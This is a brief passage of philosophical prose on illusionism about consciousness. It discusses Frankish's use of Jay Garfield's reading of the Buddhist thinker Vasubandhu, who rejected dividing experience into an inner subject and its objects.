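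Jay Garfield, whose work Frankish discusses, finds a form of illusionism in Vasubandhu, an Indian Buddhist thinker who lived some fifteen centuries ago. Vasubandhu thought it a mistake to divide experience into an inner subject and the objects that appear to it. Frankish takes this to suggest that Western philosophers who find illusionism incredible may be revealing their "cultural horizons". Vasubandhu's example indicates that a culture without modern science can reject the idea of an inner show. But he had to argue against it at length, which suggests that people around him found it natural too.
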